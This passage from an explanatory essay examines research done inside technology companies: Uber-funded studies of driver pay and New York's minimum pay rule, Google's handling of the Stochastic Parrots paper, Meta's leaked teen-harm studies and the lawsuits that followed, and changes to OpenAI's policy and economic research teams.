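| After the extra payroll tax on the self-employed | 11.77 − 0.90 | 10.87 |
| After paying for typical employee benefits | 10.87 − 1.66 | 9.21 |

Mishel assumed that drivers covered 20 miles an hour at 32 cents a mile, for vehicle costs of $6.40 an hour. He reduced this to $4.78 because drivers can deduct the expense from their taxable income. He called only his last earnings figure a wage, since employees receive health insurance, pensions and other benefits on top of their wages. That figure was below the local minimum wage in 13 of 20 major Uber markets.

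Several of these steps are debatable. The deduction for benefits suits somebody who drives full time, but not somebody who already has health insurance through another job. Uber insures drivers for part of their working time, and leaving insurance out of the costs would raise the final figure to $10.03. Wages are normally quoted before tax, so subtracting the full $6.40 in vehicle costs, without the tax adjustment, would be more consistent. That would lower earnings after vehicle costs from $11.77 to $10.15.

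The same choices can reverse Hall and Krueger's comparison with taxi drivers. They estimated that a full-time driver with a medium-sized car had costs of $5.33 an hour, which reduces the Uber driver's $19.35 to $14.02, still above the taxi driver's $12.56. Subtracting the extra payroll tax at Mishel's rate leaves $12.95, about the same as the taxi driver earns. Subtracting the cost of benefits as well leaves about $10.97, well below the taxi driver's earnings. The result therefore depends heavily on how many benefits employed taxi drivers receive, which Hall and Krueger did not examine.

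Both sides of the debate over driver pay used loose definitions of earnings. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the median driver made a profit of $3.37 an hour. Hall correctly objected that their method was flawed, and one of them, Stephen Zoepf, issued revised figures of $8.55 to $10.00. But in his reply Hall cited average earnings of $19.04 from one Uber study and $21.07 from another, and the second figure would have been about $15.80 without Uber's commission.

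### New York's minimum pay

National averages were also a poor guide to particular cities. James Parrott, an economist at the New School, and Reich studied New York under contract to its Taxi and Limousine Commission, which collected trip and pay records from all the ride-hailing companies. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018), they found median pay of $14.25 an hour after costs in a week of October 2017. They estimated costs at $8.54 an hour, far above Hall and Krueger's $5.33, partly because New York requires commercial insurance and special licences.

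Hall and Krueger estimated that Uber drivers in New York earned $23.69 an hour before costs, against $15.74 for taxi drivers. The Uber drivers keep $18.36 after Hall and Krueger's estimate of costs, well above the taxi figure, but $15.15 after Parrott and Reich's later estimate, which is slightly below it. About 60 percent of New York drivers worked full time, and 80 percent had acquired the car at least partly for the job, so most were not earning extra money in a car they already owned.

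The city had already considered capping the number of Uber drivers in 2015. Uber responded with a campaign about taxi drivers discriminating against people of colour, and City Hall dropped the bill, according to Quartz. Two years later drivers complained to the commission about low pay. The commission drafted a minimum pay standard and hired Parrott and Reich to assess it. The proposed floor was $17.22 an hour after costs, made up of the $15 minimum wage, 90 cents for paid time off and $1.32 for payroll tax. Parrott and Reich found that 85 percent of drivers earned less than that.

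Hall and the economist John Horton had meanwhile argued that raising fares could not raise drivers' hourly pay for long. Higher pay would attract more drivers, who would spend more time waiting for passengers until hourly earnings fell back. In Oversharing's *James Parrott tells the inside story of the first-ever pay floor*, Parrott recalled that he and Reich "grappled with that paper a lot". They dealt with the problem by building waiting time into the formula:

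minimum pay per trip = (0.58 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The formula adds 58 cents a mile for costs to $17.22 an hour for time, then divides the total by the utilisation rate, which is the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger. For a trip of 5 miles and 20 minutes, the total before division is $8.64. If drivers are busy 58 percent of the time, the company must pay at least $14.90. If it raises that share to 64 percent by putting fewer idle cars on the road, the minimum falls to $13.50. Uber's economists had therefore influenced the rule, though only by identifying a problem for its designers to solve.

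The commission adopted the standard on 4 December 2018, and it took effect the following February, as Parrott, Reich and colleagues report in *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) used data on 500 million trips and found that drivers' pay rose by about 9 percent in the first year. Fares rose slightly, though not much more than in Chicago, which had no such rule. Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers* notes that two of the three evaluators had helped to design the standard. The commission had also drafted its policy before it commissioned the 2018 study, and its staff reviewed the text for accuracy, so Parrott and Reich, too, had a client with a stake in the answer. Parrott later said that the commission had never updated the utilisation rates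 as intended, which left companies without the planned reward for keeping drivers busy.

### California's vote

The companies won in California. Assembly Bill 5, a state law of September 2019, set a test that its author said would make ride-hailing drivers employees. PYMNTS's *Uber Says California’s AB5 Law Could Cost 158,000 Drivers Their Jobs* reports that Uber's internal analysis found that 76 percent of its 209,000 drivers in the state could lose their work, and that some fares could rise by as much as 120 percent. The industry's campaign group, Protect App-Based Drivers + Services, publicised a higher estimate, which the consultancy Berkeley Research Group had made from the companies' internal data. The group's *Berkeley Research Group Analysis* announced that California would need 80 to 90 percent fewer drivers, a loss of 900,000 jobs.

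These forecasts counted people rather than hours of work. Mishel calculated that the 833,000 people who drove for Uber in a year did as much work as 90,521 full-time, year-round employees. Replacing them all with full-time staff would therefore cut the number of drivers by 89 percent without reducing the number of rides. Somebody who wanted to drive ten hours a week would still lose a useful source of income. The forecasts therefore described a real loss, but "900,000 jobs" suggests that much more work would disappear.

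In November 2020, 58.6 percent of voters approved Proposition 22, which kept drivers as contractors (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2023, *Analysis of California App-Based Driver Job Losses If Network Platforms Are Required*). The companies had spent $224 million on the measure, according to McCullough, Dolber and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts contributed. The coalition continued to commission research. Berkeley Research Group (2025) wrote that it had "full discretion" in analysing the companies' data, the same assurance that Krueger's contract had given ten years earlier. Nobody can check the original forecasts against events, because they described what would happen if drivers became employees, and the vote prevented that.

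## Google and Facebook: researchers whose findings embarrassed their employer

Uber's economists mostly published findings that helped their employer. Google and Facebook also paid researchers to look for harm caused by the companies' products, and some of them found it. At Google, this led to a fight over a paper that the researchers wanted to publish. At Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, the trouble came from internal studies that an employee leaked.

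### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in language and image software, founded the Ethical AI team in Google's research division in 2017. The next year she recruited Timnit Gebru to co-lead it. Gebru was known for a study that found commercial face-analysis programs misidentified the sex of up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. The team reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, so it studied the risks of technology its own division was building.

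In 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely words. According to Bender's lecture slides (2022), it started as a private exchange on Twitter, and seven authors pooled their knowledge to meet a 7 October conference deadline. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contained no experiments and surveyed known problems, such as the energy used in training, datasets too large for anyone to document, and the prejudices that models reproduce from internet text. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Bender and her colleagues advised developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first and to curate their data instead of "ingesting everything on the web".

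The subject mattered to Google because its own language model, BERT, helped run its search engine. According to a WIRED account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, the paper mentions BERT more than a dozen times. Yet Mitchell had expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

### How Google handled the paper

The paper passed Google's normal publication review before submission. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in the research division, told Gebru that product leaders and others in the company had objected to it. Gebru had to retract it or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names. She asked Google to meet certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and offered to discuss a leaving date if it refused.

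MIT Technology Review (2020) reported both accounts of what followed. Dean told colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". By his account, Gebru had set several conditions for staying, and the company had rejected them. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a last date when she returned from holiday, but that Google cut off her email before then. Google treats her departure as a resignation, though she regards it as a dismissal.

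Dean said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", VentureBeat reported in *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality*. He meant recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that the reviewers had received the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks.

Missing references are a common fault in surveys that conference referees normally deal with, and the referees accepted this paper. Google objected after it had approved the paper, and the objections came from people Gebru could not identify or answer, some of whom ran products. That procedure was seriously flawed even if all of Dean's criticisms were fair. The published version lists four authors instead of seven, with Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

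Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Both accounts could be true, but they don't show whether Google would have dismissed another employee for the same conduct.

More than 1,400 Google employees joined a protest over Gebru's departure. Some outside academics refused to review Google's papers for conferences, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), which noted that Google contributed more to AI research conferences than any other organisation. Refusing to review was one of the few penalties outsiders could impose, since Google needs academic conferences for its reputation and hiring.

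### What Google changed

Google had tightened its review of research before this dispute. During 2020 it began requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain sensitive topics, such as software that infers emotion or race from faces. *Stochastic Parrots*, in the *London Review of Books*, mentions a memo asking researchers to "strike a positive tone" about the company's technology.

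In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible AI work, and Dean promised to change how the company handled departures. Research managers told staff that they were testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects early, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. This made the review process more predictable. But the announced changes included no appeal to anyone outside Google's management and no public record of the papers it had stopped, an omission that later mattered at OpenAI too.

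DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up a unit called Ethics and Society in October 2017, with outside fellows. The unit did not last as a separate operation, but DeepMind's ethicists went on working within its research organisation. In December 2021 they and their colleagues published a survey of 21 risks from language models, which covered many of the same problems as the stochastic parrots paper. So Google's companies did release criticism of language models, and the treatment of Gebru's paper probably depended as much on particular managers and its timing as on any fixed rule. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

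### Facebook's research before the leak

In June 2014 a Facebook data scientist and two academics published an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had left some positive or negative posts out of these users' news feeds. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers took this as evidence that emotions spread through a network, an effect called emotional contagion.

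The method attracted more attention than the tiny effect, because users had agreed only to Facebook's general terms. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, had not ethically reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it independently. In October 2014 Facebook announced guidelines, training and a review panel for its research, all internal. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on industry influence, write that journals still routinely waive ethics approval for company research. Companies can therefore publish experiments that academics could not ethically run.

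Facebook continued to publish research, but selectively. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers by company researchers on how Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote, and a study arguing that users do more than the algorithm to cause polarisation. They found no published research on a Facebook intervention that failed.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking system, which decides the posts people see first, to give more weight to posts that prompted comments and reshares, saying this would bring friends and family closer. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Facebook's data scientists later warned that the change rewarded outrage, and European political parties complained that it had pushed them towards negative posts. A Facebook executive replied that people will exploit any ranking system and that the company had a team working to limit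 the damage.

The company also tested remedies for teenagers. In Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram hid the number of "likes" on other people's posts to reduce stress. Internal documents reviewed by the Shorenstein Center (2023) suggest that the project was also meant to improve the company's reputation. In 2021 Facebook made hiding the counts optional, so teenagers still saw them unless they changed the setting.

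### The Instagram slides

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's election and misinformation problems, left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September the Journal reported on the company's studies of teenagers and Instagram. The best-known slide, from 2019, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

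The studies were much smaller than the coverage suggested. For the 2019 study, researchers asked each person six randomly chosen questions about hard experiences in the past 30 days, such as anxiety or family stress. Anyone who answered yes to at least one got follow-up questions about only one of those experiences. So although thousands of people took part, the sample for each subject was small.

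| Finding | Who answered |
|---|---|
| Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls | Fewer than 150 girls in six countries, all of whom had said they had body image problems |
| Teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression | Focus groups with 40 teenagers in the US and UK, all of whom were already struggling with problems such as low mood |
| 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram | Teenagers who reported such thoughts, out of 1,309 surveyed in the UK and 1,296 in the US |

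Facebook published two of the slide decks on 29 September 2021 with its notes beside each slide. Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, defended the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Among girls with body image problems, 22 percent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other 11 subjects, including loneliness and sadness, more girls said it helped than said it hurt. About 1 percent of all teenagers surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Raychoudhury added that the studies did not measure cause and effect.

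Most of these objections are sound. Facebook's figures leave 32.5 percent of the girls who said Instagram made things worse, which is fewer than 50 people. The usual margin of error for a sample of 150 is

1.96 × √(0.325 × 0.675 / 150) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could lie anywhere from 25 to 40 percent. Even that assumes a random sample, which this was not. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that larger, peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had mostly found no link, according to Michigan Public (2021).

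Defending Facebook, Raychoudhury cited the survey as evidence that Instagram helped girls with loneliness. But if the survey could not show that Instagram harmed girls, it could not show that Instagram helped them either. In its notes to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook called the causal language in its own researchers' headlines "myopic". The company had records of what every user saw and could have run a much better study, and the weakness of these slides was a reason to do so.

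Facebook had stronger data on at least one point. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a later internal study that found content bordering on eating disorder material made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The algorithm may have been responding to these teenagers' existing interests, so the study does not prove that Instagram caused their problems.

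### The 2020 election studies

In 2020, before the leak, Meta agreed to a partnership that would give its research more credibility. It invited outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. Stroud and Tucker chose their colleagues from scholars involved in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with Facebook. Researchers in that programme had waited almost two years for data, and several had published papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users it should have included.

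This time the partners appointed an observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He attended 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read the project's emails and drafts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked him who had controlled which parts of the project.

| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
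| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Experiments | Chose the designs | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and ruled out testing new features |
| Raw data | Had no access, but checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Held all of it |
| Interpretation | Controlled it, and an academic was always lead author | Could advise |
| Order of the papers | Agreed to it | Suggested doing the experiments first |

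The first four of a planned 17 papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, Meta replaced some users' feeds with posts in reverse chronological order. According to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), the usual algorithmic feed contained more posts from like-minded sources than the chronological one, but fewer from untrustworthy sources. In another experiment, on 23,377 users, it cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had much effect on political attitudes. A third paper found that conservative and liberal users mostly saw different political news.

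Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to a body of research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the results, and *Science* objected too. Few researchers had ever claimed that Facebook alone was responsible. The academics had also kept their distance from Meta's public relations staff, and at their insistence Meta held the statement back until the papers were out. Meta was still free to describe the results as it liked. The political scientist Kevin Munger counted 18 uses of the word "independent" in its press release, in Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

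Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but said the partnership should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". For example, when academics working on one paper asked for data on who followed whom, Meta's researchers told them it was unavailable. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that others on the project were working with network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. He was more suspicious about data access than about methods, on which he saw Meta's staff offer help freely.

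Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, and that the study's researchers did not disclose them when they published. The measures reduced such content during the study. Bak-Coleman's group compares this to fitting filters on factory chimneys only while somebody measures the pollution. If the measures worked mainly through the algorithm, they would have made the ordinary feed look cleaner than usual compared with the chronological one. Wagner acknowledged that three months in the middle of an election campaign was also a poor time to look for changes in people's views.

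Academics and Meta's critics can't easily settle such disputes because they cannot rerun the experiments. Facebook cut back the data it offered researchers after news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data through an academic. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' feeds, and in 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on. Meta's newer programme with the Center for Open Science, a research nonprofit, does not let academics ask which posts teenagers saw, so they could not use it to check the finding about eating disorder content.

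### A right to data in Europe

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that they don't need the company's permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and will study one of the risks to society described in the Act. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A second provision covers public data.

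In Europe, Haugen strengthened an existing proposal. The European Commission had proposed a right of access in December 2020, and legislators were still negotiating the Act when she testified to the European Parliament in November 2021. Her testimony gave the Act's supporters concrete evidence that Facebook knew more than it published.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) compared the tools TikTok then offered with what researchers would need to study its part in the disputed Romanian presidential election, and concluded that the tools were insufficient. Also in October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for the same reason. Regulators have been willing to enforce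 the Act, but by then it was too recent to have produced much research.

The United States has no equivalent. Senator Chris Coons proposed a law on researchers' access in 2021 and was still calling for Congress to pass transparency laws in September 2025 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025).

### Lawyers and research at Meta

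Coons had just heard two former Meta researchers testify. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused the company of manipulating research to hide dangers in its virtual reality products. Five other current and former employees had come forward with him. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, drew on her four years at Meta, where she led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn's group said that Meta's lawyers had told researchers not to collect evidence about children using the headsets, and that the company had deleted or edited some of their findings. Meta called the central claims "nonsense" and said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

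Two months later, lawyers for school districts suing Meta described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). By their account, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and the participants then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect, and another compared silence about it to the tobacco industry's.

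Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot that had failed. Its designers had wanted to rule out expectation effects, in which people report feeling better after quitting Facebook because they believe it is bad for them. This is a real problem in such experiments, and a week is a short trial. But the partnership on the 2020 election later reported a similar result from a stronger design. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the vote scored about 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The Mercury pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect, which is small on average.

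Courts have disagreed about the lawyers' role. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential, except when the client seeks advice to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia's case against Meta, Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply this exception. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to limit Meta's liability. Meta replied that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

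In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a federal magistrate judge again protected the lawyers' messages but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck. In July the District's appeals court let Williams's ruling stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error". The federal case also involved in-house lawyers urging staff to alter a slide deck, so the disagreement was more about whether such advice amounted to fraud than about whether lawyers had given it.

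### The trials of 2026

Haugen's documents led to Senate hearings and state lawsuits. Senators questioned Facebook's head of safety about the Instagram research on 30 September 2021 and Haugen on 5 October. In November a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation, and in 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the states relied heavily on internal research and communications that they obtained from Meta through the lawsuit.

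In March 2026, jurors in New Mexico decided a child safety case against Meta and set the penalty at $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July. In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treating young people.

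The states' own trial began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that about $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an optional feed without personalised ranking. It must also hide like counts from teenagers, which Project Daisy tested in 2019.

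A federal judge approved the deal after raising concerns about how Meta was handling lawyer-client confidentiality, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public may learn little from them.

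In-house research at Meta influenced regulation against the company's wishes. It helped set the agenda for hearings and state laws, and then supplied evidence for lawsuits. At least 20 states passed laws on children and social media in 2025, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026), though parents' groups and academics had also been pressing for such laws.

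### Does legal exposure discourage research?

When a company studies harm, it creates documents that its opponents can use in court, whereas without that research it can say it didn't know. Corporate lawyers understand this, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta in the District of Columbia case, cites a professional guide called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Business groups would say this guidance only teaches staff to write accurately, and the slide about one in three teenage girls shows why a careful lawyer might want that. But such advice can also persuade a researcher to leave out a finding.

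The timing of Project Mercury suggests that lawsuits are only part of the explanation. Meta dropped it in 2020, before Haugen's leak and before the states sued, and its staff cited press coverage as the reason at the time. The reaction to the emotional contagion paper may also have taught companies that publishing an experiment is riskier than running one. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the studies that Meta's researchers never proposed. Product teams will keep measuring what users do because they need that data. Studies of harm are easier to cancel, since no product team needs them to launch a feature.

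A company that avoids research can still lose a case like the one in Los Angeles, where the jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for how their products worked. Part of the states' complaint was that Meta had told the public something different from what its own staff had found. Meta could have reduced that legal risk by publishing the studies in 2019 and explaining their limits, including their small samples.

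Wagner proposed legal protection for company researchers who share data and speak openly about what they know. This would have helped Sattizahn and Savage, but a company could still choose not to start a study. Giving outsiders access to data, as in Article 40, addresses this better, because a company gains less by avoiding a study if a university can do one with the same data. Outside access works only for harms that leave traces in the company's records, and only if regulators can make the company hand over those records.

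## OpenAI: from the Policy team to Strategic Futures

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, employed people to study the public effects of its models before it had a product to sell. It has often reorganised them. Between October 2024 and July 2026 it disbanded two units, appointed and lost a chief futurist, and set up a new team under a former White House official. Recent disputes at OpenAI have been about what staff could publish, whereas those at Meta were about what lawyers let researchers record.

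| Unit | Head | Work | Size and reporting line, where known | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Jack Clark | Risks of releasing models | – | Clark left at the end of 2020 |
| Policy Research | Miles Brundage | Release practices, regulation, social effects | – | Brundage went on to lead AGI Readiness |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more capable AI | Advised executives and the board | Disbanded in October 2024 |
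| Economic Research | Pamela Mishkin, then Ronnie Chatterji | AI's effects on work and the economy | Under the chief global affairs officer by late 2025 | Continues |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Explaining OpenAI's mission | Seven staff | Disbanded in early 2026 |
| Chief Futurist | Joshua Achiam | How AI will change the world | Achiam and one colleague | Achiam left in July 2026 |
| Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Frontier AI policy, public and internal | "Small"; reports to the chief strategy officer | Began in July 2026 |

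### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and released only a version about a twelfth of that size. Researchers normally published their models, but OpenAI said that people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release is meant to let the developer watch what people do with a weaker model before a stronger one is available.

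Some academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. By August two researchers from Brown University had trained their own full-sized copy, so the delay could not have kept the technology from a determined group for long. Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. But OpenAI's policy staff helped decide how the company released a model, whereas Exxon's climate scientists had no comparable say in what their company did.

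Clark, who directed the policy work, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

### Policy Research and AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage joined the Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist, and later became head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also led work on the first several system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and how the company tested for them, and published papers on language models, AI agents and the regulation of frontier AI. This is his own account, but system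 cards have remained in use after his teams ended, and other developers now publish them too.

The AGI Readiness team examined whether OpenAI could responsibly manage more powerful systems and whether the rest of the world could, partly by regulating companies like OpenAI. Brundage advised the executives and the board, and by the time he left he had told them a fair amount about what he thought the company needed to do. He said publicly that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this, and he treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question. His advice was private, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the company did next.

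Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team as Brundage left. Its economists moved under a new chief economist, and the other staff were spread across other teams. Fortune described this as part of a wider exodus, in which about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024.

### "Too much"

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. He had done much of what he set out to do, and he wanted to be less biased. He also could no longer publish on all the subjects that mattered to him, because OpenAI had become so prominent that people reviewed its output "from so many different angles". He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and still thought a company could reasonably have some, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

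Brundage's complaint is credible because he knew the rules from both sides and showed no sign of a grudge. He thanked his managers and wrote that, for most people, a job at OpenAI was among the most useful they could find. Earlier polite farewells were weaker evidence of goodwill, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms became public after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told the news site Vox about them. OpenAI then said it would drop them, five months before Brundage left.

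Brundage was more open about bias than most company researchers are. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias, and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He also thought working at OpenAI made his arguments less persuasive, even when they were sound. He believed policymakers needed to act faster because AI was improving very quickly, but found that people often dismissed this as hype when it came from a company. Leaving would give him less information about the latest systems, but he considered this acceptable because enough was already public to justify the urgency.

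After managing in-house research for years, he concluded that some kinds of policy research are better done outside the companies. He still thought some of this work should stay inside them, and he wanted people at OpenAI to argue for good policies.

### Economists and advocacy

OpenAI kept its Economic Research team together. Its leader, Pamela Mishkin, had co-written a 2023 paper estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. In October 2024 the team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University economist whom OpenAI had just hired as its first chief economist. In December 2025 WIRED reported on a dispute within the team. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, says Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a political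 strategist who had worked for President Clinton, Airbnb and Coinbase. The economists had therefore moved from a team that advised the board to a department that deals with governments and public opinion.

Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. They spoke anonymously, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two who left was Tom Cunningham, an economist who departed in September 2025 and joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in his farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy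 arm" for the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that WIRED saw. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes parts of it. Kwon wrote that his view was "not that we shouldn't talk about" hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and the leading one, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" and "build the solutions". OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the team's scope, and said the economists' "rigorous analysis" helped policymakers and the public see both the benefits of AI and the disruption.

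Kwon's message is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, and in the quoted passages he defended treating research differently from the way a university would. He has a point, because a company whose product may put people out of work ought to do more than describe the problem. But other people could work on remedies too if they saw the findings. If a worrying result has to wait until the company has a solution, it will come out later than a cheerful one, or not at all.

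Selective publication of this kind can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a team completes ten studies, six favourable to AI and four not. If the company releases all six favourable studies and one of the others, 86 percent of the published studies are favourable, compared with 60 percent of all ten. In late 2025 OpenAI's team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be right, but outsiders do not know what OpenAI held back, so they cannot tell how typical the result is of the team's findings.

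### Mission Alignment and the Chief Futurist

On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a new team called Mission Alignment, led by the safety researcher Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* notes that Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, announced her departure the same day. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public to understand that mission. This job did not require the team to tell executives when they were departing from the mission, although its name suggested that it would check the company's conduct. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026, after about sixteen months.

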